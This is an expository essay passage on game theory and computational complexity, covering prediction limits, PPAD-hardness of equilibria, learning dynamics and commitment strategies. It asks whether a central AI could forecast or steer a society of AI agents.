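But a perfectly rational player randomises only if it values heads and tails exactly equally. Suppose the record so far leads B to expect heads from A with probability 0.127. B is then indifferent only if its preferences over the four outcomes satisfy one exact equation containing that number. Only finitely many records are possible by any given round, so only finitely many such equations could arise in that round. If B's preferences were drawn from a continuous range, the chance that they satisfy any of these equations is zero. So neither B nor A ever randomises, and in every round at least one of them predicts badly.

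The full theorem covers players who also care about the future. It assumes that the private differences in taste are small, that players are perfectly rational, and that they learn only from each other's moves. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the others, and play fails to come close to equilibrium. The published abstract of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* describes the failure as occurring "a positive fraction of the time", so the players may predict well in many rounds.

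The theorem holds even for players with unlimited computing power, so faster hardware doesn't help. But it guarantees only that at least one player predicts badly. If a central AI plays against a much weaker agent, the bad predictions could all be the weaker agent's. The theorem also doesn't apply if the central AI can read the agent's program or otherwise learn its preferences. And it assumes that players never accept anything less than the best option. A player willing to lose a thousandth of a cent could choose at random when two options were nearly equal, and the other player could learn the probabilities.

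The theorem also doesn't prevent an outsider from predicting averages. Suppose each player in matching pennies assumes that the other will show heads as often as it has in the past, and chooses its best reply. The long-run shares of heads and tails then approach those of the mixed equilibrium, even though the players keep mispredicting each other's next move. A central AI that needed only these shares could predict them correctly. It would lose this advantage if it began betting against the players, because it would then be a player itself.

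### Programs that consult the same oracle

One way around these results is to let the forecaster randomise in exactly the cases that cause trouble. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used a reflective oracle to do this. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a program's questions, including questions no program could answer alone. A program can query a reflective oracle about whether another program will output 1 with a probability greater than *p*, even if that program also consults the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly *p*.

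A program could ask an oracle whether the program will output 1 with a probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong. But the oracle is allowed to answer randomly only when the probability is exactly one half, and if it answers yes half the time, the program meets that condition by outputting 1 half the time. Anyone can then state the program's odds correctly.

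Leike and colleagues used this device to construct a set of strategies that includes every strategy a computer can carry out, along with the best replies to beliefs about the set. They proved that agents using Thompson sampling can come close to equilibrium even if they don't know the game at the start. Such an agent picks one possible world at random, in proportion to how likely it thinks each world is, acts for a while as if that world were real, and then picks again. Agents that always do what looks best may never learn enough, because they avoid trying anything that seems dangerous.

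Wyeth and colleagues completed the argument for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting. Their solution avoids Nachbar's conflict because some randomising strategies have no deterministic counterpart in the set. It avoids Foster and Young's conflict because the number of possible games is limited, so tastes can't take arbitrary values, and because the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs until two actions are worth exactly the same.

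No program can compute a reflective oracle. A program can approximate one, eventually to any desired accuracy, but it can never tell when it has reached that accuracy. The players must also all use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify, though they suggest it may suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The result shows that agents can in principle reason consistently about each other, but it doesn't give a central AI a way to find out which station Holmes will choose.

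### Learning with limited computing power

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, look for a standard of rationality that real computers can meet. They start from a problem in which an agent can't both know what it will choose and choose what it knows to be best. The agent can take a payment of 0.5 or a box that contains 1 if the agent's program chooses the payment and nothing if it chooses the box. An agent that knew it would choose the payment would want the box, because the box would contain 1, but if it knew it would choose the box, it would want the payment, because the box would be empty.

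Their agents learn from experience instead. Each considers a large collection of rules, and in every round each rule recommends an action and promises a reward. A rational agent must not go on expecting more than it gets. If a rule keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it unless the rewards keep falling short of the promises. An agent can meet both requirements by holding an auction among the rules. The highest-bidding rule chooses the action, pays what it promised, and collects the reward, so rules that promise too much run out of money. In the box problem, a rule that recommends taking the payment and promises 0.5 is always right, and the agent ends up taking the payment nearly every time.

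An agent that considers every rule computable within some time limit needs slightly more time than that limit. Otherwise one of the rules could work out the agent's choice, recommend a different one, and predict the highest possible reward for it. The agent would never follow this rule, so it would never find out whether the prediction was false. A central AI could therefore consider every strategy available to slower agents, but two equally fast agents couldn't each consider everything the other might do.

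The theory also allows many outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when two such agents play each other, they can settle close to any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee with a single fixed action. In the pricing game, a seller can guarantee itself 6 by always charging the low price. The sellers might therefore learn to charge the high price and earn 10 each, even though each cares only about the current round. They might also settle on a mixture of high and low prices. A forecaster that knew both sellers were rational in this sense would still not know what they would charge.

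### Forecasts that are right on average

A forecaster can aim for calibration, which is a weaker goal than predicting each move. Its forecasts are calibrated if events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage it uses. If the forecaster uses a fixed rule without randomness, an agent that works out each day's forecast and does the opposite, like the contrary voters, can keep it from being calibrated.

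In 1998 Foster and the economist Rakesh Vohra published a proof that a forecaster can avoid this by randomising its forecasts. The agent may know the forecaster's method and all its past forecasts, but it must act before it sees that day's randomly drawn forecast. The forecaster can then come as close to calibration as it likes in the long run, whatever the agent does.

Suppose the agent has gone to Dover on 45% of the days when the forecast was 40%, and also on 45% of the days when it was 50%, so the first forecast has been too low and the second too high. The forecaster now chooses between the two at random. If the agent goes to Dover, a forecast of 40% makes the 40% record less accurate, while a forecast of 50% makes the 50% record more accurate. If the agent goes to Canterbury, the effects are reversed. The forecaster can set the probabilities of choosing each forecast so that the expected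 gain and loss in accuracy nearly cancel wherever the agent goes. They cancel more closely if the possible forecasts are less than ten percentage points apart.

This doesn't contradict Foster and Young, whose players had to estimate each other's intentions closely in nearly every round. A calibrated forecaster only has to be right on average across all the days when it gave the same forecast. If an agent alternates between Dover and Canterbury, a daily forecast of a 50% chance of Dover is perfectly calibrated, but anyone who noticed the pattern could do far better. The method also requires no knowledge of the agent, so good calibration would be poor evidence that a central AI understood the agents it was forecasting.

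Even a forecaster that understands Holmes completely may be unable to offer anything more useful than probabilities. If Holmes made the same journey a thousand times and chose at random each time, with a 40% chance of choosing Dover, a 40% forecast would be calibrated, and only foreseeing his random choices could improve on it. Moriarty could act on that forecast every time, and his payoff would still average 40.

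## How hard equilibria are to compute

Working out the odds for Holmes and Moriarty took a few lines of algebra, because each man had only two choices and whatever one gained the other lost. Linear programming makes games between two directly opposed players easy to solve at any size. In most economic games, though, the players aren't directly opposed. Two sellers, for example, can both gain if both charge the high price. In 1950 John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and choices has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. His proof uses a fixed-point theorem, as the proofs about self-fulfilling forecasts do, and doesn't give an efficient way to find the equilibrium.

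A central AI would need an efficient method to forecast a whole economy from its agents' payoffs. Most computer scientists doubt that one exists, mainly because of a puzzle about following a line to its end.

### The end of the line

A building has 2¹⁰⁰ rooms, each with at most one entrance and one exit. A directory lists the rooms before and after any given room. A visitor starts in a room that has an exit but no entrance, and the puzzle is to name any other room with only one door. Such a room must exist. A visitor who keeps walking can never re-enter a room, because each room has only one entrance and the first room has none. The number of rooms is finite, so the walk must end in a room with no exit.

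Walking room by room to the end of the path could take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which is also the number of cells in the pricing table for a hundred sellers. Any shortcut would have to come from studying the directory. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) sets out the formal version, in which the directory is a pair of logic circuits that compute the next room and the previous one. The circuits are small enough to print even though the building is vast, and a solver may examine every wire.

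In 1994 the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou defined PPAD as the class of search problems that can be efficiently translated into a puzzle about a network of lines that never branch. The puzzle gives one end of a line and asks for another end. Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is in this class. A method that Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published in 1964 finds one by following such a line. Each step is a pair of strategies that meets all but one of the conditions for equilibrium, and the line ends at a pair that meets them all.

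Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou later proved the converse, that any end-of-the-line puzzle can be efficiently translated into a game. Their game has many players with two actions each, and the probability that a player chooses its first action stands for a number. The payoffs force arithmetic relations between these numbers at equilibrium. For example, one player's number may have to be the sum of two others'. With enough players, the game carries out the circuits' arithmetic, and any equilibrium reveals the end of a line. Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng showed that two players with many actions each are enough.

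Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, meaning it belongs to the complexity class PPAD and is at least as hard as every other problem in that class. An efficient method for finding one could be used to solve every other problem in PPAD efficiently, including finding a self-fulfilling forecast of many quantities at once.

### Settling for almost an equilibrium

Few agents care about tiny gains, so a forecaster might accept an outcome in which nobody could gain much by changing strategy. If payoffs are scaled from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), then in an ε-approximate equilibrium no player can gain more than ε on average by changing its own strategy.

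In 2003, Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta published a general way to find an approximate equilibrium. They proved that if two players have *N* actions each, some ε-approximate equilibrium has each of them randomise over only about (log *N*)/ε² actions. For example, a player might randomise over all 1,000 of its actions in an exact equilibrium. If it instead draws a sample of actions using those probabilities and chooses from the sample with equal odds, the rival's payoffs hardly change, just as a poll of a few hundred voters roughly matches the whole electorate. A poll's error shrinks with the square root of its size, so keeping the error to ε takes a sample proportional to 1/ε². The sample must also be accurate for all *N* of the rival's actions at once, which adds the factor of log *N*.

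A solver can therefore try every possible sample, which takes about *N* to the power (log *N*)/ε² steps. With *N* = 1,000, an error ε of 0.5 and constants ignored, each sample has (log *N*)/ε² = 6.9/0.25, or about 28, actions. That gives 1,000²⁸ = 10⁸⁴ possible samples, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. At an error of 0.1, each sample has 691 actions and the search takes 10²⁰⁷³ steps.

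Other methods can be much faster than this search. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) describes an older method that reaches an error of 0.5 almost instantly. The first player picks any action, the second picks its best reply, and the first picks its best reply to that. The first player then chooses between its two actions with a fair coin toss. In matching pennies, where A wants the coins to match, A might start with heads. B replies with tails, and A's best reply is tails. So A shows heads or tails at random while B always shows tails. A wins half the time and could win every time by always showing tails, a gain of 0.5, while B can't improve. The method works for any two-player game because each player is making a best reply at least half the time. The result is a poor forecast, since no sensible B would always show tails.

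Over almost two decades, researchers reduced the error that an efficient method can guarantee for two players from 0.75 to 1/3. Li and Li have now reduced it to about 0.30954, using an algorithm developed with OpenAI's Codex, an AI coding agent. That error is still large in the original pricing game, where payoffs run from 4 to 14 and 0.31 of the range is 3.1. If one seller charges the high price and the other the low price, the high-priced seller could gain only 2 by cutting its price. A forecaster that tolerated an error of 0.31 would have to accept this outcome, although the only true equilibrium has both sellers charging the low price.

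When the allowed error is small, the huge search may be close to the best possible method. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) proves that for some fixed error, any method needs roughly *N* to the power log *N* steps. This running time, called quasipolynomial, grows faster than any fixed power of *N* but much more slowly than 2 to the power *N*. The proof assumes ETH for PPAD, an unproved conjecture that says roughly that the end-of-the-line puzzle takes exponential time.

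*The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, September 2026) extended the result to errors that shrink as the game grows. Under ETH for PPAD and a second assumption, PCP for PPAD, the exponent (log *N*)/ε² is essentially the best any method can achieve. Earlier proofs had not ruled out an exponent of (log *N*)/ε, which would be a hundred times smaller at an error of 0.01.

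With enough players, even a rough approximation of an equilibrium can be hard to compute. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) proves, assuming ETH for PPAD, that for every fixed error below 1, there is some number of players at which finding an approximate equilibrium takes roughly quasipolynomial time. This holds even if only some of the players have to be near equilibrium, so some games would still be hard for a forecaster who ignored 99% of the players and asked only that the other 1% come within 0.99 of their best payoff.

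The proof turns a small game into a larger one in which the average payoff is close to zero however the players act. Each player could earn nearly 1 by switching strategies, unless the players' choices reveal an approximate equilibrium of the small game. Finding that equilibrium is already hard, so finding an outcome of the larger game that leaves even a few players moderately content is hard too.

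However, the extreme cases have little practical meaning. Deng and colleagues note that an older method guarantees an error of at most 1 − 1/*k* in a game with *k* players, which is 0.99 for a hundred players. A game that is hard to solve to within that error must therefore have more than a hundred players, so its full payoff table would have more than 2¹⁰⁰ cells, too many for anyone to write down.

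An even weaker requirement is that each player avoid its worst reply. Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) found in *The computational intractability of not worst-responding* that any solution concept with this guarantee is as intractable as a pure Nash equilibrium, in which no player randomises.

### Equilibria with a mediator

Players can sometimes do better if someone coordinates them. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of strategies at random from a publicly known distribution and privately tells each player its own strategy. No player can gain by ignoring its advice if the others follow theirs. A central AI could act as the mediator.

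For example, a fine of 3 for charging the low price in the pricing game changes the payoffs as follows.

| | Seller 2 charges high | Seller 2 charges low |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller 1 charges high** | 10, 10 | 4, 11 |
| **Seller 1 charges low** | 11, 4 | 3, 3 |

Suppose the mediator chooses high/high, high/low or low/high with equal probability. A seller that hears "low" knows that its rival heard "high", so it earns 11 by obeying and 10 by disobeying. A seller that hears "high" knows only that its rival is equally likely to charge either price. Obeying earns it 10 or 4 and disobeying earns it 11 or 3, so it averages 7 either way. Neither seller has a reason to disobey, and each averages 8.33. In the Nash equilibrium where both sellers toss fair coins, each averages only 7.

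Every condition in that check is linear in the mediator's probabilities, so linear programming finds a correlated equilibrium efficiently when the players have few enough strategies to list. Economists and computer scientists have therefore usually thought of correlated equilibria as the easy kind of equilibrium to compute.

Players often have too many possible strategies to list. A delivery firm, for example, might choose how much to send along each of a thousand roads, subject to limits on fuel and trucks. If all the limits are linear, the possible strategies form a polytope. Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* that finding an approximate correlated equilibrium of a polytope game is PPAD-complete, which makes correlated equilibria as hard to find as Nash equilibria in these games.

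Anagnostides and colleagues start from a game of imitation. Player 1 tries to match player 2's choice, while player 2 tries to match *f*(*x*), where *x* is player 1's choice and *f* is a fixed rule. In a Nash equilibrium, both players must choose a fixed point of *f*. A mediator that advises both players seems to have more freedom, since it can spread its advice over several points, as long as each is an average of the points to which *f* sends the others. The researchers remove this freedom by requiring the advice to fit several slowed-down versions of *f* at once, which forces one of the mediator's points to be close to a true fixed point.

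The proof applies only when the mediator's list of possible combinations is no longer than a fixed power of the game's size and the allowed error shrinks as the game grows. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion for games played in turns in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*. They showed that finding an exact correlated equilibrium of such a game is no harder than PPAD, and is PPAD-complete if the mediator's list must stay within certain limits.

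### What the proofs take for granted

Nobody has proved that PPAD problems are hard. Their solutions are easy to check, so if P equals NP, every PPAD problem has an efficient algorithm. A proof that PPAD is hard would therefore also prove that P does not equal NP. Computer scientists can't rely on NP-completeness as evidence of hardness either. As Garg, Pandey and Srinivasan explain in *Revisiting the Cryptographic Hardness of Finding a Nash Equilibrium* (2015), no PPAD problem can be NP-complete unless NP equals coNP. That would mean every "no" answer to an NP question has a short proof, as every "yes" answer does, which most researchers think is false.

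The best evidence that equilibria are hard to compute comes from cryptography. Chen, Freitag and colleagues (2025) show in *Unambiguous SNARGs for P from LWE with Applications to PPAD Hardness* that PPAD is hard if learning with errors is hard enough. Learning with errors is the task of solving linear equations whose right-hand sides contain small random errors. Several modern encryption schemes depend on the difficulty of this task, so a fast general method for finding equilibria might threaten them.

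The more precise results above need the stronger assumption, ETH for PPAD. It is named after the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a 1999 conjecture that every method for solving a problem called 3-SAT takes time exponential in *n*, the number of variables. The problem is to decide whether the variables can each be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables.

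AI systems have disproved the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that solving 3-SAT with *n* variables takes time exponential in *n* in the worst case. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that beats this limit, and Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time as 2 to a power that is proportional to *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*) and, for large enough *n*, smaller than any fixed fraction of *n*.

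The improvement has no practical effect so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than the about 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

The new algorithms don't contradict ETH for PPAD either. An end-of-the-line puzzle can be written as a 3-SAT problem because its solutions are easy to check, so the new algorithms speed it up slightly in theory. But Deng and colleagues point out that ETH for PPAD has always allowed savings of that size in the exponent.

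Still, researchers had relied on ETH for a quarter of a century before two AI companies refuted it within a day. Brunner and colleagues show that many results based on ETH still hold, with slightly weaker bounds, under an older hypothesis that assumes less. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026), a paper on network design, reports that theorists disagree about whether even a weakened ETH is reasonable. ETH for PPAD now deserves less confidence than it had a year ago.

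The other assumption, PCP for PPAD, may be safer. It says that finding even a rough solution to a certain kind of circuit is PPAD-hard (at least as hard as every PPAD problem), where a rough solution may get a fixed share of the gates wrong. OpenAI has announced a proof, but *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) still treats PCP for PPAD as a hypothesis, and Anagnostides and colleagues won't rely on the proof until human experts have verified it. If the proof is correct, Golowich's result will depend only on ETH for PPAD.

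### Bounds that need no assumption

Some limits on finding equilibria have been proved outright, because they concern the number of messages or questions needed rather than the number of computational steps. Suppose each of *n* players has two actions and knows only its own payoffs. Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein proved that, in the worst case, the number of bits the players must exchange to find even an approximate equilibrium grows exponentially with *n*. According to Deng and colleagues, this holds when the players may use randomness and a small share of them may be far from equilibrium.

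This bound resembles Nisan and Segal's bound for dividing goods and has the same weaknesses. The worst case requires payoffs with no simple pattern, and an AI agent can avoid the long exchange by sending its program instead.

Similar bounds apply to the number of questions a solver must ask if it can learn about a game only by asking what a player would earn if everyone acted in a certain way. Rubinstein proved that the number needed to find a Nash equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players. Anagnostides and colleagues proved a similar bound for correlated equilibria, subject to the same limits on the mediator's list and error.

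A central AI that lacks the agents' programs therefore faces a lasting worst-case bound on finding equilibria. If it has the programs, only the conditional results about computation still apply.

### Which market prices are hard to find

Lange's board needed prices at which supply equals demand for every good. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that such prices exist under broad conditions, again using a fixed-point theorem. How hard these prices are to compute depends mostly on what the agents want.

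*Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (Becker, Fries and colleagues, 2025) surveys the known cases. Equilibrium prices are easy to compute if each agent's benefit from a good is proportional to the amount it gets, so that a tenth truck is worth as much as the first. They are also easy to compute in exchange markets where the goods are substitutes, meaning that a rise in one price never reduces demand for another good.

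Equilibrium prices are PPAD-hard to find when agents want goods in fixed proportions, as a bicycle maker wants two wheels for every frame. In Scarf's example, where prices circled forever, the agents had preferences of this kind. With only three agents, a computer can find the prices easily, but no efficient method is known when the number of agents can grow. Prices are also PPAD-hard to find if the benefit an agent gets from each extra unit of a good falls in steps, for example if the first ten tonnes of steel are worth 3 each and any more are worth 1 each. Such preferences are common in real markets.

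Approximation doesn't always help here either. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues, 2026) studies buyers who have fixed budgets and whose benefit from each extra unit of a good falls in steps. If the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is true, finding the prices is PPAD-hard even when each buyer can receive a bundle worse than the best it could afford, by some fixed amount, and all the budgets are equal. Dworkin's auction is a market with equal budgets, because every user's agent gets the same amount of virtual currency. A central AI running it for millions of agents might therefore be unable to compute the prices.

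Agents can trade without first finding equilibrium prices. In *The Complexity of Exchange* (2005), the economist Robert Axtell compared a central auctioneer, who must find one set of prices for everyone, with small groups of agents who trade whenever all of them gain. He argued that the second process reaches an efficient allocation after a number of trades that grows only polynomially. Different groups trade at different prices along the way, and the order in which agents meet affects who ends up rich.

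In Scarf's economy, trade between pairs would fail. Agent 1 wants agent 2's good, agent 2 wants agent 3's, and agent 3 wants agent 1's, so no two agents can both gain from a swap. If all three meet, each can pass half a unit of its good to the agent that wants it, and they reach the efficient allocation in a single trade without anyone computing a price.

Axtell's argument is useful to a central AI that only wants an economy with little waste, because the AI can leave trading to the agents. It is less useful for predicting who will own what, since that depends on the order of the trades.

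### If no computer can find it

These hardness results concern the worst case, and equilibria are easy to compute in many kinds of games. One kind is games on networks without loops, where each agent affects only its neighbours. Another is games with a few possible actions where only the number of agents choosing each action matters, such as the El Farol bar game. The Lemke–Howson method also usually finds an equilibrium of a two-player game quickly, although it takes exponentially many steps on some games.

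Even simple games can have equilibria that are hard to compute. *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games* (Batziou, Fearnley and colleagues, 2026) studies two-player games in which every payoff is 0 or 1 and very few are 1. If each row and column of each player's payoff table contains at most two 1s, an equilibrium is easy to find. If the limit is three, finding even a close approximation is PPAD-hard. Nobody knows whether the games that a society of AIs would play are mostly easy or hard.

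A more serious objection is that a society can't compute what no computer can. As the computer scientist Kamal Jain said, "If your laptop cannot find it, neither can the market." Suppose a society of AIs always reached an equilibrium within a year. A computer could then find the equilibrium by running copies of all the agents through a simulated year, using about as much computation as the society itself. So if no computer of realistic size can find equilibria, the agents won't reliably reach them either.

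A central AI has to predict what the agents will actually do. If they never reach equilibrium, a planner that assumes they do may waste enormous effort finding a state that the economy is never in. The hardness results therefore limit one common method of prediction, computing the equilibrium, but leave open whether another method would work.

### Learning that never settles

Agents can fail to reach an equilibrium even in a simple game. Suppose A and B play matching pennies, where A wins if the coins match and B wins if they differ, and they take turns switching to their best reply. Both start with heads. B switches to tails, A switches to match, B switches back to heads, and A matches again. They repeat these four combinations forever and never reach the equilibrium, in which each plays heads half the time at random. An observer who had watched one full cycle could predict every later move,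 while a forecaster that assumed equilibrium would give heads and tails a 50% chance each time.

The economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 2003 that this failure is general. They studied uncoupled learning, in which each agent adjusts its strategy using its own payoffs and what the others do, but not the others' payoffs. No smooth, deterministic rule of this kind leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game. Later researchers found rules that usually get close to an equilibrium by experimenting at random, but Babichenko and Rubinstein's bound implies that any such rule must sometimes be extremely slow, because the agents may need exponentially many bits of information and each round of play reveals only a few.

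In 2023 Jason Milionis, Papadimitriou and two colleagues proved that for some games, no continuous rule for updating strategies leads to a Nash equilibrium from every starting point, even if every agent knows everyone's payoffs. The games they used were degenerate, roughly meaning that they depended on exact ties between payoffs, which a tiny change would break.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity*, proved that for games without such ties, there are rules that always lead to equilibrium. But they conjectured that agents can't compute these rules efficiently unless P equals PPAD, which would mean that every PPAD problem could be solved efficiently. They confirmed the conjecture for three families of rules. If it holds in general, the difficulty of computing equilibria explains why learning agents fail to reach them.

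Some equilibria are also less stable than others. In the pricing game with a fine of 3, the two equilibria with different prices survive small disturbances, but the one in which both sellers toss coins doesn't. If one seller becomes slightly more likely to charge the high price, its rival does better by charging the low price, which gives the first seller even more reason to charge the high one. Mathematicians give each equilibrium an index, which is +1 for the two stable ones here and −1 for the unstable one. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (2026) shows that finding an equilibrium with an index of +1 is among the hardest problems in PPADS, a class that contains PPAD and may be harder. The equilibria that agents are more likely to stay in may therefore be harder for a forecaster to find than equilibria in general.

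Learning fails to settle more often in some games than in others. In 2013 Tobias Galla and Doyne Farmer simulated pairs of players who each had 50 possible actions and randomly chosen payoffs. The players gradually came to favour actions that had earned high payoffs. Their behaviour usually settled down if they forgot the past quickly, but often became chaotic if they had long memories and one player's gain tended to be the other's loss. In the chaotic cases, tiny differences at the start led to very different play later. Many AI agents will have long memories and competing owners. But two players with random payoffs are a crude model of an economy, where contracts and habits keep behaviour steady.

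### Forecasting the path instead

If the agents never reach equilibrium, a central AI could try to forecast the path they take. Over a short period, this is much easier than finding an equilibrium. If the AI knows how the agents learn and their current state, it can run their programs for a thousand rounds and see what they do. This takes as much computation as the agents use, no matter how hard the equilibrium would be to find.

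Chaos limits prediction only if the forecaster's information is imperfect. If small differences double every round, an error of one part in a million grows as large as the measured quantity itself in about 20 rounds, and measuring a thousand times more accurately delays this by only about ten rounds. Software agents have exact states that someone can copy, so a central AI with complete copies would start with no error. It would still have to predict every outside input the agents receive, such as a customer's order or news of a delayed ship, and any of these could change the course of a chaotic system.

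If a society followed a path like the visitor's walk through the building with 2¹⁰⁰ rooms, predicting where it would finally settle could be harder than finding an equilibrium where it might settle. Any room with a single door solved the original puzzle, but a forecaster must name the room where the visitor's own walk ends. Papadimitriou showed that this problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. That class includes every NP problem and probably much harder ones.

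Long-run averages are often easier to predict. In 2000 Hart and Mas-Colell described a simple rule for agents that know only their own payoffs. For example, an agent charging a low price calculates how much more it would have earned if it had charged the high price in every past round when it charged the low one. The larger this regret, the more likely the agent is to switch to the high price. If every agent follows the rule, the shares of rounds spent on each combination of actions approach the set of correlated equilibria, without a mediator. Anagnostides and colleagues cite a similar result by Foster and Vohra for agents that best respond to calibrated forecasts.

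A central AI could use this to make a coarse prediction about the sellers who face a fine of 3. In every correlated equilibrium of that game, high/high occurs no more often than either high/low or low/high. In the long run, the sellers will therefore both charge the high price in the same round at most a third of the time, whichever equilibrium they approach and even if they never settle on one. If the central AI wants high prices all the time, it can conclude, without predicting individual prices, that a fine of 3 is too small.

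## The case that steering needs little prediction

A central AI that finds a fine of 3 too small can raise it to 5 without forecasting anyone's prices, and every seller then does best by charging the high price. The last of the five views is a generalisation from such cases. On this view, a controller can often get the result it wants even though agents may be unpredictable in detail.

### Winning without foreseeing the moves

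Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity, make the argument with chess. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that predicting the moves of the chess program Stockfish would require playing at least as well as it does, though anyone can predict that they will lose to it. They expect that when AIs steer the real world, the outcome will likewise be easier to predict than the individual actions.

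Their example is about an onlooker predicting a strong player, whereas here the central AI is the strong player. But Stockfish doesn't need to forecast its opponent's moves either. It looks for moves that will still be good after the best reply, and a worse reply leaves it better off. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives its rating as 3700, more than 800 points above the human record, and argues that it wins without understanding every position better than people do.

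Winning is easier for Stockfish because any of a vast number of different checkmates will do. If it had to deliver mate with a particular knight on move 40, even a weak opponent could often prevent it.

Unlike a society, chess has two players, fixed rules, and a board that both can see. One player's gain is always the other's loss, so they have nothing to bargain over. Agents in a society can form alliances, hide what they are doing, and change the rules. Chess players also start with equal armies, while a central AI might start with far more or far fewer resources than everyone else.

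People have tested that last difference by removing some of the program's pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, whose estimated rating is about 1100 (a master's is 2200), describes playing Stockfish this way. titotal won nine games out of ten when Stockfish started without its queen, and about half when it started without both bishops. When it was missing only a rook, Stockfish won about 20 games in a row. titotal concludes that some disadvantages are too large for any amount of intelligence to overcome.

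Newer chess programs can overcome larger handicaps. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 slow games in which Leela started without a rook against strong players, including two international masters. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. In *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Leela started without its queen, while its opponents started without a knight. It scored over 86% in its first 300 fast games, mostly against international masters. Only one player, an elite grandmaster, met the challenge of finishing ahead of Leela.

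Leela manages this by predicting its opponents. A side without its queen loses against perfect play, so a program that assumes perfect replies has little basis for choosing a move. A comment on the LessWrong copy of titotal's essay *When do brains beat brawn in chess* explains that programs built for these handicaps assume good but imperfect opponents. According to *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, Leela trains for these handicaps against networks that imitate human players. A player can ignore how its opponent thinks unless it is short of pieces and has to exploit the mistakes that opponent is likely to make.

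### Binding oneself first

Commitment means openly binding oneself to a rule or strategy before others choose. Suppose a central AI runs a power grid and wants a factory to expand. It can hold power in reserve for the factory, which lowers its own payoff by 1, or sell that power elsewhere. The factory gains 1 if its size suits the power supply and nothing otherwise. The central AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

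| | Factory stays small | Factory expands |
|---|---|---|
| **AI sells the power** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **AI reserves the power** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both choose at the same time, the AI earns more by selling the power than by reserving it, whatever the factory does. The factory can see this and stays small, so the AI gets 2. If the AI first commits to reserving the power, the factory expands and the AI gets 3.

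The AI can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy. If it reserves the power with probability 0.51, the factory averages 0.51 by expanding and 0.49 by staying small, so the factory expands. The AI then averages 0.49 × 4 + 0.51 × 3 = 3.49. With an even mixture, the factory averages 0.5 either way, and if it chooses to expand, the AI averages 3.5.

Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, analyses the same game with the leader's payoffs all lower by 1. He stresses that the commitment must be absolute and visible to the other player. A promise to reserve the power would fail because the factory knows the AI would gain 1 by breaking it. The factory must also see the odds but not the result. If the AI tossed a fair coin and announced the result before the factory chose, it would get 2 half the time and 3 the other half, an average of only 2.5.

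Commitment removes the endless guessing that Holmes and Moriarty faced. The factory no longer has to guess what the AI will do, so the AI doesn't have to guess what the factory expects. The AI needs to know only which option the factory prefers at given odds. When two players are directly opposed, commitment neither helps nor hurts the player who commits. Moriarty could have published his 0.6 probability of choosing Dover and still averaged 40.

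The best commitment can also be easier to compute than an equilibrium. In 2006 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed how to find the best commitment in polynomial time for any two-player game whose payoff table one can write out. For each of the follower's actions, the method solves a linear program to find the leader's best mixture among those that make the follower willing to choose that action. The leader then commits to the best of these mixtures. In the power game, let *q* be the probability of reserving the power. If *q* is at most one half, the factory stays small and the AI averages 2 − *q*, which peaks at 2 when *q* is 0. If *q* is at least one half, the factory expands and the AI averages 4 − *q*, which peaks at 3.5 when *q* is one half. Since 3.5 is higher, the AI commits to reserving the power with probability one half.

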